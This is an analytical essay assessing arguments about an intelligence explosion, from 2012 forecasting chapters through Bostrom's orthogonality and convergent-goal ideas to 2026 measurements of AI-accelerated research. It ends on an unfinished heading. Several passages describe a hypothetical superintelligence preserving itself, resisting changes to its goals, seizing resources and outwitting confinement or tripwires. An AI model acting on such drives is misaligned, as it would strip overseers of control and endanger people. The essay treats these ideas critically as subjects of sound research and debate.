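Muehlhauser and Salamon consider six ways of forecasting human-level AI and find weaknesses in each. The simplest is to ask experts, but their long-range predictions are often little better than laypeople's. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012, few if any experts expected human-level AI within five years, but many expected it by 2050 or 2100.

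Another method is to extrapolate the growth of computing power. Vinge did this in 1993, but ten years later he acknowledged that powerful enough hardware might arrive before the software did. The method suits whole brain emulation better, since evolution has already produced the software, but the date still depends on how much detail an emulation has to copy. Reproducing the brain's network of neurons would take far less computation than reproducing all its proteins.

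A third approach is to track how many human abilities machines have matched. Nobody knows how to divide up those abilities or how much weight to give each, and progress may not be steady. Someone who watched an infant's progress in mathematics might predict that the child would learn calculus in the year 3000, and then see the child learn it at age 17.

Evolution is a fourth guide, which Chalmers had also used. But only creatures on a planet where evolution produced intelligence can ask the question, so we would observe that success whether it was almost inevitable or an extraordinary fluke.

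The fifth method measures progress per unit of research effort. A man who digs 100 metres a day will finish a ten-kilometre ditch in 100 days, but the work will go faster if twenty more people join him with mechanical diggers. Similarly, a forecaster using this method must also predict how many researchers will join the field and what tools they will have.

The last method treats the failure so far to build human-level AI as evidence. Muehlhauser and Salamon count from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field. In their toy model, somebody tosses a weighted coin every year, and human-level AI arrives the first time it lands on "AI". Nobody knows the weighting. At the time of the chapter, 56 years had passed without success. If the annual chance is *p*, the probability of 56 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁶.

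The first three probabilities of failure below follow the chapter's examples, with the figure for 1% calculated from the formula. The last column, which is not in the chapter, shows the chance of at least one success in the 88 years from 2012 to 2100, calculated as 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸⁸.

| Annual chance of human-level AI | Probability of 56 years without it | Chance of it between 2012 and 2100 |
|---|---|---|
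| 90% | 10⁻⁵⁶ | almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 57% | 59% |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 0.009% |

The 56 years of failure practically rule out the first coin and are strong evidence against the second. Someone who initially thought 10% and 1% equally likely should now favour 1% by about 200 to one. But the same record favours a one-in-a-million coin over a 1% coin by less than two to one, although the 1% coin makes human-level AI more likely than not by 2100 and the one-in-a-million coin makes it almost impossible. Muehlhauser and Salamon acknowledge this, and offer the model only as a starting point to revise using other evidence.

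To get a single figure from the model, a forecaster has to decide how plausible each weighting was at the outset. The chapter refers readers to Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every weighting from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) for success on the next trial. Muehlhauser and Salamon do not apply the rule to 2100, but the calculation is short. After 56 failures, the chance of failing again is 57/58 in the next year, 58/59 in the year after that, and so on up to 144/145 in the eighty-eighth year. These fractions multiply to 57/145, or about 39%, so the rule gives a chance of about 61% for human-level AI by 2100.

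That number depends heavily on the starting date. The chapter mentions two alternatives to Dartmouth: Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008. A third possibility is 1872, when Samuel Butler published *Erewhon*, a novel whose characters fear that machines will overtake them.

| Starting date | Years without success by 2012 | Chance by 2100 under Laplace's rule |
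|---|---|---|
| 1872, *Erewhon* | 140 | 38% |
| 1950, Turing's paper | 62 | 58% |
| 1956, Dartmouth conference | 56 | 61% |
| 2008, conference on general AI | 4 | 95% |

The 2008 date gives the highest figure because it leaves out most of the failures. Using monthly trials instead of yearly ones would hardly change the results. A bigger weakness is that the model keeps the annual chance constant, as if a year of research in 1960 were as likely to succeed as one in 2060.

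Muehlhauser and Salamon list reasons why progress might slow down or speed up. Hardware might stop improving at its usual rate, easy discoveries might run out, or a disaster might cause society to collapse. People might also decide not to build human-level AI, which both Chalmers and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter considered the most likely obstacle. Progress might speed up because of better hardware, larger datasets, advances in neuroscience and a growing number of scientists. Companies would also profit from replacing workers with machines, and the advantage of being first could set off an arms race between governments.

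The chapters' clearest figures on acceleration concern algorithms. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue played chess at world-champion level, using about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. Six years later a program called Deep Junior reached the same level with a hundredth of that computing power. This is strong evidence that software can improve quickly, though chess is a single, well-defined task.

They also give weight to two theoretical designs. Hutter's AIXI is an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, favours the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly, but an approximation had learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite any part of its own program once it had proved that the change was useful. Schmidhuber cited these designs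 in reply to Chalmers, who had said that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The designs describe general intelligence in precise mathematical terms, but they leave open how much computing power and how many further discoveries a practical version would need.

Muehlhauser and Salamon think it would be a mistake to be 90% confident either that human-level AI will arrive by the end of the century or that it won't. Taken literally, that allows any probability between 10% and 90%. They call this "a significant probability" and say that the claim is reasonable but not scientific, because technological forecasting is not advanced enough. When Muehlhauser invited comments during peer review, in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, a reader new to the subject wrote that it was not clear how this conclusion followed from the discussion before it. The criticism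 is fair, because the evidence makes it hard to dismiss human-level AI by 2100 but does not single out a probability.

### From human level to superintelligence

For the second claim, Muehlhauser and Salamon rely mostly on the physical advantages of computers over brains. A human brain has 85 to 100 billion neurons and must fit inside a skull, while a machine could fill a warehouse. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second at most. Neurons also fire too slowly for the brain to quickly perform any computation that takes more than about 100 sequential steps.

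Software is also easy to copy. If one AI became 10% better at earning money, its owner could replace all the other AIs with copies of it, whereas a person who learns a skill improves only their own work. Copies with the same goals would cooperate more easily than people do. Engineers could also edit a digital mind and test the result far more precisely than a surgeon could with a brain.

Some of these advantages are less decisive than they look. A reader of Muehlhauser's draft objected that copies would tend to duplicate one another's research and neglect the same ideas, so a billion Einsteins might all ignore quantum physics. Muehlhauser and Salamon also define intelligence as the power to achieve goals across many domains, divided by the resources used. By that definition, extra hardware does not make a machine more intelligent, because it increases the resources used as well as the power.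 This hardly affects the danger, since people would have as much reason to fear a powerful machine as an efficient one.

The explosion would begin, as in Good's argument, once machines were better than humans at designing AI. In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Salamon draw on the economist Robin Hanson to explain why the acceleration might come late. Humans would limit the speed of the project until machines did all of the work. Suppose every design task takes humans equally long and machines do their tasks instantly. Automating half of the tasks then doubles the project's speed. Going from 50% to 51% raises it only from 2 to 2.04 times the original speed, while going from 98% to 99% raises it from 50 to 100 times.

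Slow progress at first would therefore not rule out abrupt progress later. But this reasoning concerns how quickly machines could do the existing work of AI design, not how much each new design would improve on the last. On that question, Muehlhauser and Salamon refer readers to Chalmers but add no evidence for his proportionality thesis.

### Why extinction would be the default

The argument that a superintelligence would do something harmful depends on two ideas that Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

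The first is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which is useful whatever the end is. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating the decimals of pi. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

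The thesis bears on the dispute between Hume and Kant that Chalmers had left unsettled. Bostrom thinks Hume's view supports it, but his argument does not depend on Hume being right. Even if a fully rational being would have to be moral, a machine might be excellent at planning but lack whatever else full rationality requires, so it could be extremely powerful without being moral.

The second idea is that agents with very different final goals would share certain intermediate ones, known as convergent instrumental goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had developed it in two papers of 2008. Muehlhauser and Salamon list four such goals:

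- **Self-preservation.** An AI that no longer exists cannot pursue its goal.
- **Keeping its final goals.** If its goals change, its future self will no longer work towards the present ones.
- **Improving its own intelligence.** Better decisions make success more likely.
- **Acquiring resources.** Nearly every project needs matter and energy.

Bostrom adds better technology as a category. He also shows how a machine with a modest goal could seek unlimited resources. A machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the machine would continue if nothing else served its goal better.

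He qualifies the idea. Software that can easily copy itself may have no reason to preserve a particular copy. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it, or forgo knowledge that takes too many resources to acquire. Rivals may also already control the resources it would need to expand, so the case for unlimited expansion is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals.

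Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that a superintelligence would surpass humans in manufacturing, science, persuasion and strategy, so people could not negotiate with it any more than chimpanzees can negotiate with us. Its final goal might be almost anything, and it would resist attempts to change that goal. It would also want resources, including those people need to live. Unless its programmers had specifically made it preserve what humans value, it might destroy humanity as a side effect. They conclude that convergent instrumental goals suggest that "the default outcome from advanced AI is human extinction".

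This is a much stronger statement than anything in Chalmers's paper, and it goes beyond what the two ideas can establish. The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it can't show that disaster is the default. Muehlhauser and Salamon's conclusion also requires assuming that programmers will probably fail to give the machine suitable goals, and that it will be powerful enough for the failure to be fatal. Bostrom is more careful, writing that an agent calculating pi would in many situations have reason to eliminate threats to itself, and that this indicates a danger. A reader of Muehlhauser's draft complained that its section on these drives built a lot of speculation on little evidence. Neither chapter cites an experiment in which an AI system pursued such goals, so in 2012 the case was almost entirely theoretical.

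### Controlling the explosion

Muehlhauser and Salamon think extinction is avoidable. They hope for a "Friendly AI", a machine with stable goals that people would endorse, which could speed up discoveries such as cures for cancer. They are less hopeful about confining an AI, or about tripwires that shut it down when it misbehaves, because these measures would pit human intelligence against superhuman intelligence. An "Oracle AI" that only answered questions would have its own dangers, and even if it worked, another team might soon build something less safe.

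The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed a "Nanny AI" that would delay the singularity while people worked out what kind they wanted. Muehlhauser and Salamon suspect that specifying its goals would be nearly as hard as building a Friendly AI. They mainly recommend that safety research advance faster than capabilities research so that the first superhuman AI is safe, and they warn that humanity may not get a second chance.

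### Why human values are hard to specify

A Friendly AI needs good goals, and Muehlhauser and Helm try to show how difficult it would be to write them down. They begin by separating intelligence from virtue, because people tend to assume that a very intelligent machine would also be honest or modest. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines might be more moral than humans, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that whatever explains this pattern in humans need not apply to machines. They prefer the term "superoptimizer" for a machine that is extremely good at achieving its goals, whatever those are.

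Their central thought experiment features a "Golem Genie", after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told. The genie announces that it will return in fifty years to collect a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. It has enormous power and takes its instructions literally. Muehlhauser and Helm consider what would happen if it, or a superoptimizer, received various familiar theories:

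- **Maximise pleasure.** The machine might fill the universe with tiny digital minds, each endlessly repeating one blissful experience. If the instruction covered only human pleasure, it might alter people's brains so that lying still felt wonderful.
- **Minimise human suffering.** The surest method would be to kill everyone painlessly.
- **Satisfy human desires.** People's desires conflict, so the machine might find it easier to rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie on the ground.
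- **Obey a set of rules.** If the rules were separate from its goals, the machine would treat them as obstacles and get round them. If they were part of its goals, it would need exact definitions of words such as "harm" and "human".

They also don't trust a machine to learn morality from examples. They repeat Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's story about the army training a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network worked on the original photographs but failed on new ones. The pictures with tanks had been taken on sunny days and those without on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. A superintelligence might likewise learn the wrong lesson from moral examples, and the mistake might not show until the system faced a situation unlike any in its training.

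Muehlhauser and Helm admit that these cases do not cover every moral theory. They list about a dozen others and invite readers to test them in the same way. The results also depend on the genie taking its instructions literally. A machine clever enough to outwit humanity would presumably understand what its makers had meant, but they would still have to get it to care about that. That is a narrower problem than writing out a complete moral theory, though not necessarily an easy one.

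The rest of the evidence comes from psychology and neuroscience. In one experiment, researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes secretly swapped in the other one. Most of the men didn't notice the swap and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. In another case, researchers showed the word "walk" to the right hemisphere of a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected, and he got up. When asked why, he said he wanted a drink. His left hemisphere had produced this answer without having received the instruction.

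Moral judgements seem no more transparent. Muehlhauser and Helm cite studies in which the smell of fresh bread, a faint bad smell or a feeling of cleanliness affected people's judgements. Research on how the brain makes choices suggests the same, since at least two systems contribute. One repeats actions that were rewarded before, the other plans towards goals, and the two can value the same option differently.

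This evidence counts strongly against asking people to write down their values from introspection, but less strongly against having a machine work out those values by studying people's behaviour and brains, which is closer to what Muehlhauser and Helm recommend.

### What people would want if they knew more

Muehlhauser and Helm propose starting from ideal preferences, those people would have if they were better informed, were more consistent and had thought things through. They note that people already have desires about their desires, as when someone wants cake but wishes not to want it. Yudkowsky had suggested in 2004 that the first self-improving AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want in common if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

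This approach would leave room for moral progress, which a machine that enforced the values of 2012 would prevent. Reflection might also remove contradictions within one person's values and between different people's. As a starting point, Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that researchers might be able to extract a coherent set of preferences from the brain's planning system, if that system is more consistent than people's actual choices.

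The chapter leaves the hardest questions open, including whose values to extrapolate, how to do the calculation without causing harm, and whether different people's values would converge. In a commentary printed after it, Jordi Vallverdú argued that there are no universal values to discover, because communities build their moral codes on different basic concepts. If he is right, ideal preferences might not yield a single set of goals even in principle. The chapter is therefore more persuasive about the problem than about the solution. That the problem is unsolved supports the claim that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be dangerous, but it doesn't show how likely programmers are to fail, especially with decades to work on it.

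### Hanson's commentary

The editors also printed Hanson's reply to the main chapter, which argued that the worries it raised have little to do with AI in particular. Human power has grown at an accelerating rate, and values have changed faster along with it. People therefore see more change in a lifetime and share the world with younger generations who are more powerful and have different values. Hanson thought it matters little whether those descendants are machines or biological.

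Hanson was also wary of trying to guarantee that AI would have good values. Every team building AI would have to agree on those values, or the first to succeed would have to stop the others. He called this "value totalitarianism" and compared it with a government that gives up economic growth to keep political control. He doubted that it was feasible and disliked the concentration of power it would require, but he conceded that it should be among the options.

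Muehlhauser and Salamon had answered an earlier version of the objection in a footnote. They wrote that conflicts between generations have destroyed particular peoples, but a singularity might destroy the whole species. The difference is real if their account of superintelligence is correct. Hanson's point about power is harder to dismiss, because they themselves say that a Friendly AI with enough of a lead could permanently prevent anyone from creating an unsafe one.

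### Whether the chapters compared AI with other hazards

Muehlhauser and Salamon conclude that AI "poses an existential threat to humanity", but they do not say that the threat is greater than any other. At one point they group superhuman AI with "other powerful technologies" that may pose some risk of human extinction. They mention other kinds of disasters mainly as events that might delay AI by causing society to collapse. In the 2011 abstract, Salamon and Bostrom likewise said that AI "poses significant existential risks" without comparing it to anything else. The Singularity Institute ranked AI above other risks elsewhere, but not in Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter.

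A reader also could not work out a ranking from the chapter's figures. The probability in the first claim could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the second claim gives only "a good chance", and the third is about what an uncontrolled explosion "could" do. Calling extinction the default does not supply the missing probability, because it leaves out the chance that people will control the explosion.

The other chapter comes closest to a ranking. Muehlhauser and Helm write that the Golem Genie's ultimatum would make moral philosophy a bigger and more pressing problem than climate change or nuclear war, and that the genie resembles a superintelligence. But in the story, the genie is certain to return on a known date, and nobody can stop it. The comparison with climate change and nuclear war shows how urgent the problem would be under those conditions, and Muehlhauser and Helm do not estimate how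 likely those conditions are.

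## Has the intelligence-explosion argument withstood criticism?

Muehlhauser and Salamon relied on Chalmers for the claim that better machines would design still better ones, so a flaw in his argument would weaken the 2012 chapters too. A symposium on his paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* drew 26 contributions from philosophers and scientists. Chalmers replied in 2012, mainly to those that discussed the paper in detail, and kept his conclusion.

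### Objections from the symposium

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, challenged the extension premise, which relies on "extendible methods" that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. He argued that no such methods exist if two classes of problems, P and NP, differ. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly. Most computer scientists believed that the two classes differ, which would mean that no program can always find an answer quickly for some problems whose answers are quick to check.

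Planning a delivery route shows why this might matter. Suppose a program takes twice as long for each town added. A computer a thousand times as fast could then handle only about ten more towns in the same time.

Muehlhauser and Salamon replied that McDermott had defined an extendible method too strictly. His definition required each improved program to solve, within the time limit, every problem up to a certain size in one of the hardest classes. An intelligence explosion requires only that programs come to outperform humans by a wide margin. Humans can't solve all those problems either, and a planner that finds nearly the shortest route is still very useful. McDermott told Muehlhauser that he agreed with this reply. The reply did not address his other complaint, that Chalmers had not shown that any existing method would extend far enough.

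Hanson accepted the forecast but not the need for Chalmers's analysis. He expected mental capacities to grow enormously within centuries simply because historical trends would continue. He also regarded the conflict between humans and machines as an ordinary one between generations, a view he repeated in his commentary on the review chapter. Muehlhauser and Salamon answered that this conflict could destroy the whole species, which shows why the stakes might be higher. Hanson's objection is not to the argument's premises, so it gives no reason to think an explosion is less likely.

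Hutter asked what it could mean for intelligence to explode, and distinguished thinking faster from thinking better. If a simulated society and its surroundings all ran a thousand times faster, the inhabitants would notice no difference, but people outside would see them do a thousand years of work in one year. Hutter also discussed whether intelligence has an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, for example, a player who never makes a mistake cannot improve.

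Chalmers had partly anticipated both points in 2010, when he treated speed separately from intelligence and listed a limit on intelligence as a possible obstacle. Anyone assessing the danger needs the outsiders' view, because humans would still think at their old speed. A civilisation that was only faster could therefore be dangerous even if Hutter would not call it more intelligent.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz doubted the idea of general intelligence, as David Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If no such single quantity exists, it can't grow explosively. Chalmers's best answer is the version of his argument based on a narrower capacity, such as programming ability. But its defenders then have to show that growth in that capacity would bring the powers people worry about.

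### Yudkowsky's attempt to state the disputed quantity

None of these exchanges settled how much one gain in intelligence would contribute to the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report MIRI published in 2013, Yudkowsky tried to turn this into a question economists could study. He called the disputed quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its thinking to obtain more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more thinking. The return is the amount of extra thinking it gets back.

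The arithmetic resembles that of a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each unit of improvement leads to *k* further units. If *k* is below 1, the total approaches a limit, as in the earlier examples where each gain was half or nine-tenths of the one before. If *k* stays at 1 or above, the total grows without limit.

Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution, computer chips and chess programs. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and he argued that natural selection would not have kept enlarging them if the returns had been falling steeply. This is some evidence that better brains were within reach, but weaker evidence about self-improvement, because natural selection did not get better at improving brains as they grew.

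The history of chips poses a similar problem. Engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, while their brains stayed the same. If the engineers had been programs running on those chips, each doubling would have made them think faster, and the next doubling might have come sooner. We can't estimate how much sooner from the historical trend alone.

Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down a curve relating investment to return and say which curves the historical record rules out, but he did not arrive at an estimate. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom condensed the same question into a formula in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals quality-weighted design effort divided by the difficulty of further progress. He argued that effort would be high and difficulty low. Thorstad replies that many of Bostrom's examples, such as giving a machine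 the whole Library of Congress to read, are plausible improvements but fall far short of superintelligence.

### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He gives five reasons for disputing the growth in machine intelligence that is supposed to follow.

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold, but in one of Bostrom's models it does so in under eighteen months. Thorstad considers such growth so unusual that it needs very strong evidence, including evidence that it would last. A 1960 model of world population fitted the past well but implied an infinite population by 2026.

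However, the amount of evidence needed depends on the conclusion. Thorstad disputes the claim that a machine will become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than a human. A machine only two or three times as capable as the best human strategists might cause a catastrophe if it ran quickly and in many copies. His objection is therefore stronger against the explosion that Chalmers described than against the claim that advanced AI is dangerous.

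His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. Replacing human researchers with machines would not make the remaining ideas easier to find.

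Even so, progress can accelerate if research effort grows faster than productivity falls. Let *A* be the capability of AI systems. Suppose that research productivity falls in proportion to *A*^β, while effort rises in proportion to *A*^α because the machines do the research. Then

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(α − β).

Progress speeds up if α is larger than β and slows down if α is smaller. If the two are equal, *A* grows by a steady percentage. Chalmers's repeated gains of 10% can arrive at regular intervals only if α is at least as large as β.

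The semiconductor figures suggest that β is about 0.2. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. Productivity fell eighteenfold over that range, so it halved each time the number of transistors rose roughly 35-fold. If a 35-fold rise had also more than doubled the research effort, without extra spending, progress would have accelerated. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include falling productivity. His example shows that β is greater than zero, but the dispute also depends on α, and β may be different for AI.

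Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. Hanson's point about automating AI design, which Muehlhauser and Salamon cited, uses the same arithmetic. A tenfold increase would still be enormous, so the importance of this objection depends on the size of the part that can't be improved.

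The fourth is physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they use too much energy, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers accepted that physics sets limits but doubted that humans were near them. Thorstad gives good reasons to expect growth to stop eventually, but we can't tell from them whether it would stop before or after superintelligence.

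Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and modelling oil reservoirs. The chess result partly reflects the Elo rating scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A steady rise in points is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Chalmers had warned that the intelligence-explosion argument might hold on one scale but not another.

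Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that has risen exponentially. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, now offers one. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete with 50% reliability. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, puts the figure for software tasks at about four minutes for Anthropic's best model in March 2024 and twelve hours for a model two years later, a 180-fold increase. This is a good answer to Thorstad's challenge, though a task that takes 180 times as long need not require 180 times the intelligence. Spending on computing power also rose quickly over those years.

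Thorstad is most persuasive about the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers had supported by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He points out that Turing worked at the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. The example therefore can't show that the thesis would hold over many generations of machines.

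### AI systems doing AI research

In 2012 nobody could test the proportionality thesis on machines, because they did very little AI research. In August 2026, however, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and was reported by Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, and humans still supervised the work Claude led.

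The figure does not measure how much faster the research went. If machines did 26% of the work instantly and humans did the rest at their old speed, the project would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that humans lead, or smaller, if the 26% consists mostly of easy tasks.

The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about fifteen employees, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

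According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this figure may be lower because METR underestimated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

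Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outside readers therefore have to take the 80% largely on trust. The timing also suggests some caution, because according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company still thought in August that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast.

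Reports by staff are weaker evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said AI made them about four times as productive. METR (2026) had serious doubts about a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, partly because its sample was small and because of how its questions were framed.

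Anthropic's experiments are more informative because they compare models with one another and with people. In one, a model must speed up code that trains a small AI system, without breaking the code. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The multiple depends on how inefficient the original code is, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast.

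Another experiment tested whether agents running on Claude could research how a weaker AI model might reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

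Choosing what to do next has proved harder for AI models. Anthropic took 129 cases in which one of its researchers had pursued an unproductive approach, and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The models are therefore useful for catching mistakes, but their judgement is still much worse than good human judgement.

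OpenAI's results are uneven too. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a model after training). These results make Prinz's doubt about a single scale of intelligence look reasonable, although uneven abilities have not stopped AI from speeding up research.

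These findings support the extension premise. People have kept improving the methods behind current AI, and on some research tasks the systems went from below to far above skilled human performance within a year or two. This progress also answers much of McDermott's complaint that nobody had identified a method that would extend far enough. The findings do not yet prove the premise for intelligence as a whole, because the systems still lag behind good researchers in choosing problems and deciding which results to trust.

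### What a doubling implies about the next one

The amplification premise is harder to assess, because research can go faster this year without continuing to accelerate. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study or see its redacted evidence.

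Cotra treats progress as coming from two sources, more computing power for training and better methods for using it. Suppose that each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. She uses a range of two to three times the normal rate.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so that

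rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With no extra computing power, doubling or tripling the rate requires four to nine times as much labour. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times. She emphasises that the figure is very uncertain. Her estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, though such reports have the weaknesses already described.

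If she is right, a tenfold increase in research labour has only doubled the pace of progress. Doubling it again would be harder still. In the example with two equal sources, progress would have to rise to eight units a year, with seven coming from better methods. This would take about 49 times the original labour, compared with 9 times for the first doubling, even if ideas did not become harder to find.

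AI might supply that labour, since companies can copy software and run it faster. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic has already found that human engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. It also says shortages of chips or electricity could slow progress, though it considers a stall unlikely.

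If METR is right about the cause, the effort supplied by AI has recently grown faster than research productivity has fallen, which means that α has been larger than β in the earlier formula. This is much better evidence for the proportionality thesis than the comparison with Turing, because it concerns machines helping to build better machines. But Thorstad's objection to that comparison also applies here, since one year is a small part of the curve, and Chalmers's argument holds only if the pattern continues until machines are far beyond humans. The evidence makes an intelligence explosion considerably more plausible than it was in 2012, but it doesn't show how far the explosion would go.

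It also leaves open what would happen without people. Good and Chalmers described machines designing their own successors, but in late 2026 humans and machines still design them together. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

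### The timing forecasts in late 2026

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI before 2040 would surprise him. Muehlhauser and Salamon's toy model would have made it less surprising. The model applies Laplace's rule, counting each year from 1956 to 2012 as a failure, and gives a chance of about 20% that human-level AI would arrive by 2026 and 33% by 2040. Leading AI researchers were closer to Chalmers. In a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, which Thorstad cites, the median answer among top-cited researchers was a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070.

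Whether human-level AI already exists in late 2026 depends on how strictly we apply the definition. Current systems outperform the average person on a great many intellectual tasks, but fail at some things in ways a capable person would not. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, there will be little doubt that human-level AI exists, twelve years before the date Chalmers had in mind.

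The more aggressive forecasts have done better than Chalmers's. Kurzweil's date of 2030 looks reasonable, and Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 has not yet ended. But Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Yudkowsky's of a singularity in 2021 were both far too early. Chalmers distrusted forecasts based on computing power because he thought software was the main obstacle. New ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, did matter, but Anthropic says that such breakthroughs come years apart and that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Added computing power has therefore helped more than Chalmers expected.

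This progress strongly supports Chalmers's equivalence premise, that human-level AI will arrive before long unless something prevents it. The progress came from training neural networks on large amounts of data, not from emulating a brain as in his main argument. Developers therefore can't count on the roughly human values that he expected an emulation to start with, and have to instil suitable values by other means.

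## Did the Cambridge centre launch in 2012 to study AI above other risks?

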